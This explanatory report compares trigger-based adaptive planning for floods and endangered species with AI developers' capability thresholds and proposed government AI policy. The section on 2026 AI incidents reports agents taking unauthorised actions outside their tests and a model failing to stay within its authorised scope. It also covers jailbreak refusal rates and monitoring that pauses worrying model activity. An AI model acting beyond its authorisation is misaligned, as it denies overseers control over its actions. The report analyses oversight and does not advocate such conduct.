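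Binding rules can greatly reduce the water available to users. The 2008 opinion also required managers to control the position of the boundary between fresh and salt water in the autumn. According to *The Consolidated Delta Smelt Cases*, in which water users challenged the opinion, this would take an estimated 300,000 acre-feet of water in a middling year and 670,000 in a dry one. The larger amount could supply up to two million households for a year. An agency that has to obey its triggers therefore has a reason to set them at levels it will rarely reach. In an article on enforceable triggers, Nie and his colleague argue that agencies can also design them to promote learning, but regard where to set them as the hardest question. Some groups want early triggers that leave a margin for safety, while the people who would lose water have reason to want later ones.

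Agencies also need a way to correct a trigger that turns out to be wrong. The working group could revise the smelt matrix without another formal consultation, which was quick but let officials rewrite a matrix meant to constrain them. Formal revision gives outsiders a chance to object, but may leave managers following a number they know is out of date. Fischman and Ruhl see a lasting mismatch between the flexibility of adaptive management and legal requirements for transparency, public participation and final decisions. Craig and Ruhl think administrative law should change to accommodate the method. An agency can reduce the problem under existing law by scheduling public reviews of its triggers, as long as the current triggers remain binding until each review is finished.

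## How often adaptive plans are carried out

The Dutch, London and New Zealand plans are among the best-known examples of adaptive planning, and a method can look better in its famous cases than elsewhere. Researchers have surveyed the whole field several times and found many studies and a lot of official guidance, but few plans that anyone has fully carried out.

### A decade of pathways studies

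Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) closely read 238 papers for *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*. They started from 1,442 papers that cited at least one of three early works on adaptation pathways, kept those that described a case, developed the method or reviewed the literature, and added 26 others. Of the 238 papers, 167 included a case study, and 68 of the case studies involved stakeholders. They point out that even a study with stakeholders did not necessarily lead to a plan.

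Few of the papers dealt with monitoring. Only 18 identified indicators to watch, and 13 set trigger values, usually so that a computer model could generate pathways. *Adaptation pathways to inform policy and practice in the context of development* (Sparkes, Totin and colleagues, 2023) found the same gap in a journal's special issue. Of the issue's twelve cases, only one empirical study, in rural Mali, included monitoring and evaluation, though some of the others were literature reviews with nothing to monitor.

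Haasnoot and colleagues conclude that few pathways have been fully implemented anywhere, but give no number. Full implementation is a hard test for a plan whose later measures may not be due for 50 years. The Thames plan could not pass it before 2070, even if everyone met every deadline. A fairer test would be whether planners have taken the steps due so far and are still watching the indicators, but Haasnoot and colleagues don't count plans that way.

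The long timescale is not the only explanation, however. The survey gives three other reasons:

- Most planning rules expect a fixed plan, and adaptive ones are hard to fit into them.
- Decision-makers don't want to leave developers uncertain about what they will be allowed to build.
- Developers press for quick profits, and the politicians who approve their projects think in short political cycles.

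These explanations come from the researchers' own experience and a few earlier studies, so nobody knows which matters most. But they fit the cases. Officials in Hawke's Bay feared lawsuits from developers, and Louisiana cancelled its diversion after a change of governor. An earlier survey of 13 Australian projects found that many councils had used pathways in their decisions, but that unclear responsibilities and unclear legal and financial consequences made it hard to act on the results.

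Haasnoot and colleagues also cite a 2023 assessment of coastal adaptation in 61 regions, which found some evidence of pathways-like studies in eight, mostly in rich countries. It covered coasts rather than papers about pathways, so it is probably a better guide to how common the approach is.

### Plans that assume agreement

An older criticism is that pathways suit only some kinds of problem. In *Reconceptualising adaptation to climate change as part of pathways of change* (2014), Wise, Fazey and colleagues argue that planners have mostly used pathways where the goal and the decision-maker are clear, conditions in which they consider pathways a powerful tool. But where people disagree about goals, or where institutions and vested interests help cause the problem, a plan that takes the goals and institutions as given will deal only with the immediate danger. For example, a council might keep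 raising a wall without questioning the rules that encourage people to build behind it.

Planners now use pathways in contested settings too, but Werners, Wise and colleagues (2021) describe their usefulness as unproven, especially in practice and in complex disputes. In *Adaptation pathways*, they searched 232 publications and found 47 practical applications, which they reduced to 19 distinct cases. Some planners tried to keep performance above a threshold, others to help people with different interests learn and plan together, and others to prepare for a complete change in how a place works. There was little evidence about which approach suits which situation. Researchers seemed to base their choice more on how they understood the problem and which methods they already knew than on the circumstances of the case.

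If people can't agree on a threshold, Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that planners can begin by deciding the order of the measures and leave the threshold ambiguous. This can get work started, as it did with Dutch freshwater supply. But American judges have rejected plans for being vague about when officials must act, so a plan that begins this way needs a deadline for settling the threshold.

### A trial in Sweden

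Carstens, Mossberg Sonnek and colleagues (2019), in *Insights from Testing a Modified Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways Approach*, tested a simplified version of DAPP in three Swedish municipalities planning for sea-level rise. The process was designed to fit into three six-hour workshops. Participants first agreed on the problem and the events they wanted to avoid. They then identified weak points and possible measures, drew up pathways, and discussed how to monitor them.

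The participants learned to think about what their towns could withstand, and they came up with new ideas. But they used their better understanding of the uncertainty to justify static solutions. According to Haasnoot and colleagues, they believed the law hindered adaptive solutions, had no experience with pathways, and did not want to prescribe future actions that might be hard to enforce.

A trial in three municipalities can't show how common this reaction is. The worry about enforcement is reasonable, though, because the value of an adaptive plan depends on whether somebody takes the later steps. The sea wall example from the beginning shows by how much. If the sea rises fast, the wall with room to grow costs 180 million and the fixed wall 400 million, but the first figure assumes that the town raises its wall in time. Suppose that a town that fails to do so pays 420 million, the same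 400 million as with the fixed wall plus 20 million for a foundation it never used. Let *q* be the chance of a fast rise and *p* the chance that the town follows through if one happens. Then, in millions,

*expected saving from the wall with room to grow = 240 × p × q − 20*

The saving is positive only if *p* × *q* is more than one in twelve. If the chance of a fast rise is 20%, the town needs at least a 42% chance of following through. If it is 11%, the town needs at least 76%. A town that expects to follow through only half the time should build the fixed wall unless it thinks the chance of a fast rise is above one in six. So the Swedish officials may have been right to choose static solutions, if they judged their successors correctly.

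### Base rates from related practice

Two older surveys of related practice give a rough idea of how often officials follow through. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, looked for real examples of adaptive management, the method behind the American court cases:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles on adaptive management in ecology and related fields | 1,336 |
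| Articles that gave it strong emphasis | 316 |
| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that also compared the results with a conceptual model | 13 |
| Projects among those 13 that lasted more than ten years | 4 |

The last 13 projects were checked for six elements: goals, at least two management options, a rigorous way to interpret the results, action, regular monitoring, and adjustment in response. Waterfowl management in the United States had all six and had lasted 25 years, while some other projects tested only one option or ended within three years.

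Fewer than 5% of the articles claimed to carry out adaptive management, but many of the others never set out to describe a project, so this figure doesn't show how often projects fail. It is more informative that 13 of the 54 self-described adaptive management projects (24%) published enough to show they were learning systematically. Both figures leave out managers who learn from their results but don't publish them. Another 58 articles described projects still being planned or set up, some of which may have succeeded later.

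The other survey covers American regulation. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for programmes in which regulators had committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and systematically sought new evidence for the review. They found 32 federal initiatives that appeared to fit, mostly in environment, health and safety.

McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the plans because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because the plans involved no substantive changes to rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they found no confirmation that an agency had kept any of them. Among the rest, some agencies had changed their rules without gathering new evidence, while others had gathered evidence but made no changes. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on how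 its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

Five programmes, or 16%, remained. They cover air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutritional standards for people and for animals. The share among ordinary regulations is presumably much lower, because the survey began with programmes already described as reviews.

The air pollution programme is a working example. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. Agency staff summarise the latest science, outside specialists check the summary, and officials then decide whether to propose a new standard. The agency often ran late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it completed reviews for the six pollutants, relaxing some standards and tightening others. It first measured all suspended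 airborne particles, then concentrated on those smaller than 10 micrometres and later on those smaller than 2.5, as research showed that the smallest did the most harm.

This one programme may matter more than dozens of abandoned ones. By one estimate that McCray and colleagues cite, reducing particles accounts for 90% of the benefits of American clean air rules, which account for about three quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. Its review schedule was also a legal duty, so outsiders could go to court when the agency missed a deadline, whereas the six unconfirmed review cycles were set out only in policy statements.

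Neither survey gives a rate that applies directly to pathways, because adaptive management requires more experimentation than DAPP and an air quality standard is easier to revise than a sea wall. But both surveys suggest that outsiders shouldn't assume a plan will adapt just because it is described as adaptive in its title or on its first page.

### Who writes the record

A small group of researchers has written most of these reviews. Haasnoot and her co-author Jan Kwakkel both helped develop DAPP. Another co-author, Judy Lawrence, also worked on *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation*, the 2025 review of New Zealand practice. Russell Wise, who led the 2014 critique, also worked on the 2021 and 2023 reviews.

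The more favourable conclusions therefore deserve caution. For instance, Haasnoot and colleagues report that pathways have given decision-makers greater confidence, but their main evidence is that many places have used the method. The finding that few plans have been implemented is easier to believe, because it counts against work the researchers have spent years on.

The way reviewers select papers can also bias the evidence. Cradock-Henry, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions, options, and actions in the face of uncertainty*, narrowed 257 articles to 49. They excluded anything not published in a peer-reviewed journal and articles that didn't explain their method clearly enough to be repeated. These criteria make sense in a study of methods, but they exclude councils' own plans and progress reports, where failures would be most likely to appear. They can also hide successes, since a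 council that raises its dike on schedule has little reason to write a journal article about it.

Thorough applications are mostly in a few places that adopted the method early and had funding and multi-year programmes, such as the Netherlands, New Zealand, London, New York and Bangladesh. Haasnoot and colleagues found few in Africa or South America. The success of a well-funded Dutch programme is little evidence of what a poor coastal town could do with the same method.

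### The missing comparison

Studies that have followed adaptive and conventional plans over the years and compared the damage, costs or delays are hard to find. The 2024 survey found 36 papers that evaluated pathways quantitatively, but their methods, such as cost-benefit analysis, estimate in advance how a plan would perform. A model that starts the next measure automatically whenever it reaches a trigger sets *p* in the sea wall formula to 100%.

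Other fields have the same gap. The book chapter *Measuring success of adaptive management projects* says that research on how to evaluate adaptive management seems to lag well behind efforts to promote it. In *A good idea or just an idea*, Hansen, Braddock and Rudnick (2023) note that several highly cited reviews recommend, but do not evaluate, ways to adapt conservation to climate change.

By June 2012, 47 of the world's least developed countries had completed national programmes listing their priorities for adaptation, but according to Wise and colleagues, few had been implemented. Governments also neglect conventional plans, so without a comparison, we can't conclude that adaptive plans are carried out less often.

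It would take a very long time to learn from flood records whether adaptive plans prevent more flooding than conventional ones. Suppose a district has a 1% chance of serious flooding each year under a conventional plan and a 0.5% chance under an adaptive one. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 years of observations for each type of plan, such as 235 districts over 20 years. In practice they would need more, because one storm can flood many neighbouring districts at once.

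Researchers could learn sooner by comparing what planners do in councils with similar coasts and budgets, some with adaptive plans and some without. After following them for ten years, researchers could count the houses each council had allowed on land needed for later defences, the years it took to act once a decision was due, and the money it spent on works that turned out to be the wrong size. The comparison would be much fairer if a government offered DAPP training to a random half of its councils before the rest. The Swedish workshops took only three days, so the training would not be expensive.

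Planners could also write down the conventional plan they would otherwise have chosen. Later reviewers could then test both plans against the sea levels and prices that occurred. Anyone judging the Thames plan now has to guess what a fixed plan would have looked like. A public register could record every adaptive plan and its triggers on the day of adoption, so that researchers could include abandoned plans when they calculate how often reaching a trigger led to action in time. The four places in Hawke's Bay that have passed their trigger points would count as failures.

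The results might not favour adaptive planning. The extra monitoring will have gained councils little if they fail to act on triggers about as often as they miss ordinary deadlines. If councils with adaptive plans act later than those without them, the method may be doing harm by giving them a respectable reason to wait.

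## Capability thresholds at AI developers

The leading AI developers also have trigger-based plans. Their triggers are *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic and OpenAI each reached a major threshold about three years after publishing their first plans, whereas planners in London and the Netherlands set triggers that they might not reach for decades.

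Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the idea as an "if-then commitment". If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay releasing or developing the model if they aren't ready. For example, a developer whose model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get such help. By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they intended to write similar ones.

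### How the design compares with a flood plan

| Part of the plan | Flood defence | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Sea level at a tide gauge | Scores on tests of a dangerous ability |
| Trigger | A rise of 20 cm | The capability threshold |
| Prepared action | Start work on a higher dike | Add safeguards, or delay training or release |

Tests of AI models are harder to interpret than tide gauges. Most of the tests that developers used in 2024 were much easier than what a model would have to do to cause a catastrophe. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposed that developers also design "limit evals", the hardest tests they could in principle run. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive,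 but it comes close to measuring the capability itself.

A developer can stop training its own model while it builds safeguards, whereas the district in the Dutch example couldn't stop the sea while it built a dike. A developer that notices the danger in time and is willing to accept the delay therefore doesn't have to predict when it will need the safeguards.

DAPP planners also map several routes, so they have another measure to turn to if the first proves too slow or too weak. Anthropic's policy lists one set of planned safeguards for each threshold, with no alternative. Dutch law sets the flood standard that dike managers must meet, but an AI developer chooses its own threshold, runs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and can rewrite the policy. Karnofsky noted that companies had given little explanation of how they chose their thresholds.

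### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

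Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. For each threshold, the company now lists what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and separately what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Its reason, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

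This argument has some merit. A Dutch district that strengthens its dike is safer whatever the next district does, but a developer that withholds a dangerous model protects the public only until a rival releases a similar one. Owners of the Thames walls depend on one another similarly, but in most of London the Environment Agency can bring a neglected wall up to standard and charge its owner. Anthropic cannot make its rivals meet a standard, so it relaxed its own obligation.

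Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about the risks. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as supporting California's AI safety law, filtering biological content aggressively and delaying a model called Mythos. These decisions are some evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. But the company chose each one at the time, and outsiders can't tell from good past choices what it is obliged to do next.

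Some commitments remain, but they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic aims to follow its own industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them. It must also delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This duty lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Safety Valve, the strategy in RAND's 2003 study, similarly let governments relax the milestone once it cost more than 1% of GDP. Anyone could have checked that limit, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell how far ahead it is. If two evenly matched developers relied only on Anthropic's rule, neither would have to delay. Anthropic adds that it would strongly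 consider pausing in other cases too.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, was the ninth version of the policy in less than three years and the fifth that year. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. Adaptive planners would expect revisions as evidence comes in, but a developer can also move a threshold because a model is getting close to it, and outsiders need to be able to tell which reason applies. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which need approval from its board but not from any outside body.

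### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that improves itself. On 5 February 2026 the company announced its first High rating for cybersecurity, for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution. It also began a trial of trusted access for people who work in cybersecurity.

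On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had concluded this only the night before. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

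The step from High to Critical took just under seven months. A developer that needed a year to build safeguards for a Critical model and started when its models reached High would have been about five months late unless it paused.

The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, though an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

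According to AFP, OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. The threshold changed how the company released the model but didn't keep it off the market for long.

### Thresholds and incidents

In the summer of 2026, both companies found that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions outside the tests they were supposed to be doing. Some of the strongest measures that year followed these incidents:

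| Month in 2026 | Action | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | A written threshold, as a precaution |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | An incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical |
| August | Anthropic announces a pause in some training | Incidents |
| September | OpenAI restricts Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions | A written threshold |
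| September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | Incidents |
| September | OpenAI shelves the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests |

The first pause is hard to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI might well have paused after the incident alone. Anthropic's measures are easier to attribute. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that teams Anthropic had moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs.

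The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to incidents as well. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on whether it obeys limits, so a developer that watched only those thresholds could have missed the problem.

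After the incidents, OpenAI introduced a rule that resembles a binding trigger. Fortune (2026) reports that new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and pause the activity automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Under the rejected plan for the delta smelt, by contrast, officials could meet, discuss the readings and do nothing. But OpenAI's rule pauses only a single activity, and doesn't cover whether the company should train a more dangerous model.

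### Anthropic's research threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build and the model that needs it is a year away. The company can wait three months before starting. If progress doubles in speed, the model is six months away, and the safeguard will be three months late even if the company starts immediately.

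Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, provided that automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it expects a doubling, before observing one.

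In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this finding using a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to a newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

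METR's separate eleven-week investigation, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of two. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

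The choice of signpost also matters. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. People may overestimate such gains, and even a real gain needn't speed up progress by the same factor, as Anthropic warns in its policy. But a company can measure a faster trend in benchmark scores only after it has built the models.

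Anthropic's own account changed within about two weeks, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably hadn't crossed it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one where the research is heading.

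Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The decision may have appeared in the prospectus partly because companies are legally liable to investors for misleading statements in such documents.

### What Anthropic did next

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test its models more systematically for harmful tendencies, and publish the results. It had finished one measure in advance. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the participants in its public reward programme, and completed this work on 6 October, almost three months before its deadline.

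But a company that followed the plan for this threshold could keep training more capable models, though it would have to do a lot of security work. Anthropic recommends that all developers show they can keep such models out of the hands of even well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

On 30 November Amodei went beyond what the plan required, announcing that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

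Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. If a company produces a new model every six months, a 14-day wait that it can't make up elsewhere slows it by about 7%. If AI cut that cycle to one month, the same wait would slow it by about a third. The rule therefore has little effect now but would have more if research accelerated. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 60-day wait would slow the company by a quarter on a six-month cycle and by two thirds on a one-month cycle.

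### What outside evaluators can do

METR's access has improved, but Anthropic still controls much of what the public can learn from it. For an October review of another part of the August report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, though it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). For the November investigation, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

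Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that withholding details made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The concern is fair, since publishing the methods could add to the acceleration. It is a weaker reason to withhold them from a trusted evaluator, who did see them. But METR also lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss, and Anthropic relied on expectations about future models when it declared the threshold met.

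Anthropic has met the research threshold, so its policy now requires a full external review whenever a risk report covers a model past that threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their conclusions, but they can't overrule the company. The chief executive and a designated member of staff decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks, they also need approval from the board and from a trust that helps oversee the company.

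In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He wants legislation to go further and let regulators block training and releases.

### Did the thresholds hold?

The framework probably affected Astra's release, because OpenAI declared the model Critical as it gathered evidence and restricted the functions that made it dangerous. But nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have restricted those functions anyway after that summer's incident. OpenAI also faced little commercial pressure to disregard the threshold, because it was ready to begin the release within days of confirming the rating.

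Anthropic never had to make a significant sacrifice to keep its pledge to pause. The company withdrew the pledge more than eight months before declaring the research threshold met, because it expected that keeping it might require too great a sacrifice. Then, in November, it accepted a delay that its plan for the threshold did not require. So far, the longest delays to training have come from decisions that no written threshold required. Those decisions may reflect well on the people who made them, but the same people or their successors can reverse them just as freely.

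The thresholds have been more useful for checking companies than for constraining them. Because Anthropic had defined "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling, METR could compare the figure of 1.97 with that definition and publicly disagree with the company. A promise to "be careful as research speeds up" would have given them nothing definite to disagree about. GovAI notes that the frameworks also served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, where a regulator may eventually enforce duties that a company can't rewrite.

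Anthropic's next decision is due in January 2027. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Satisfaction is a weaker trigger than a sea level or a refusal rate, because only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied.

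## Proposals for adaptive public policy on transformative AI

A government could set thresholds that AI companies can't rewrite, unlike the ones companies set for themselves. Researchers have proposed several adaptive policies for governments preparing for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the proposals rest on argument rather than a working model.

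### What the proposals ask governments to do

In two articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, Max Reddel proposes that AI governance researchers use the computer methods that water planners use. Analysts would simulate companies, regulators and users, each following its own rules, and search for policies that do well on several objectives at once. They could then test those policies in tens of thousands of futures to find out when a licensing rule, for example, fails. A government would get a set of policies to choose from, with their trade-offs. This is the proposal closest to RDM, but Reddel only sketched the model. Whoever builds it will have to guess how companies respond to regulators, and the results may depend heavily on those guesses.

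In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) is more concerned with what happens after safeguards fail. AI companies have plans for their own models, but they don't know what cloud providers, power companies and ministries would do in a crisis, and those organisations don't know each other's plans either. Mengesha wants a public authority to keep a registry of planned responses. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and each organisation would file what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would check these plans for gaps and clashes, such as two agencies counting on the same engineers.

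A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger was reached and it did nothing. Officials at Hawke's Bay and on the smelt working group faced no such penalty. A minimal registry would need scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

Mengesha's argument draws on experiments in which players can pool money to prevent a shared catastrophe. When players don't know how much money is needed, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it to succeed. The registry would make it easier to predict what others will do, though it wouldn't reveal where the danger begins. Mengesha admits that organisations might file plans they can't carry out, and that companies might lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list.

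A RAND crisis exercise about a robot insurgency gives the idea some support. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted a detailed response plan, tougher infrastructure and rapid technical analysis in place before the crisis.

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening safety standards after interim test results, because harm in closely connected systems can multiply while a regulator waits, whereas the burdens of acting early often only add up.

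Suppose a restriction costs $20 million, and the harm, if it is real, costs $10 million if the government contains it now. If the harm doubles every month, it will cost $640 million in six months, and acting now is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds about 3%. If the harm instead grows by $10 million a month, it will cost $70 million in six months, and the chance has to exceed about 33%. The case for acting early is weaker where the benefits of AI also compound, because the restriction delays those benefits and so costs more than $20 million.

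Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, applies similar ideas to ministries, courts and other public bodies that use AI. These bodies would track what models can do, sort uses by risk, and agree in advance on conditions that automatically trigger human review or suspend a system. They would revisit these arrangements every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the framework.

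### RAND's strategies for the United States

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six archetypal strategies and ends with several "no-regret" steps on which the country could begin to build a strategy. The early work on the Thames was no-regret in this sense, because all four packages of measures began with it. "Low-regret" would be more accurate, since few steps have zero regret in every future. Money spent preparing for AI, for example, is partly wasted if progress stalls.

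Building the government's ability to assess AI systems is a good candidate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warns that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, run six times, that made the need clear. Participants playing senior American officials heard that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have crossed a threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

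Some participants were most worried about falling behind China and wanted to speed up American work, while others were more worried about safety and preferred an understanding with China. They all had to judge whether the claims were true, so a government that could check them would be better off under either policy.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. The government would make the AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy has a process goal: to avoid disaster and leave leaders with as many long-term options as possible, rather than to win the AGI race or slow it down. The argument draws on the Cold War, when each superpower had less reason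 to strike first once both could absorb a first strike and still retaliate.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for resilience, using four hypothetical futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents offset some of them. One country might gain $100 billion a year from advanced AI but lose $40 billion a year to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains as much and loses only $10 billion a year. The second country's total net gain would catch up six years after the first country started. This result depends on the first country not using its lead to keep the second one out.

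### What the EU's AI Act can already change

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already has some adaptive parts. Kolt and colleagues note that the Act itself is hard to amend, but that officials can change certain key provisions through secondary legislation, technical standards and a code of practice.

One of those provisions is a threshold for computing power. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives the developer extra duties, such as testing for serious dangers. The European Commission can change the figure without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states first have three months to object, or six if they ask for an extension. That is fast for legislation, but Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models grew four-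 to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, it would at least double in six months.

The threshold is easy to measure but captures only part of the danger. Xavier points out that much recent progress has come from further training after the initial run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without using much more computing power in the initial run, and raising or lowering a threshold that tracks only that run wouldn't solve this.

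As adopted, the Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. But Kolt and colleagues find it unclear what information would lead the EU to add a use to the high-risk list or remove one. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because regulators can't anticipate every contingency and may do better with broad standards and room for judgement.

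American judges were stricter about the smelt plan, which also left officials to decide whether to act. A regulator can satisfy both concerns by committing to a minimum response to dangers it can already measure and keeping the power to act sooner on others.

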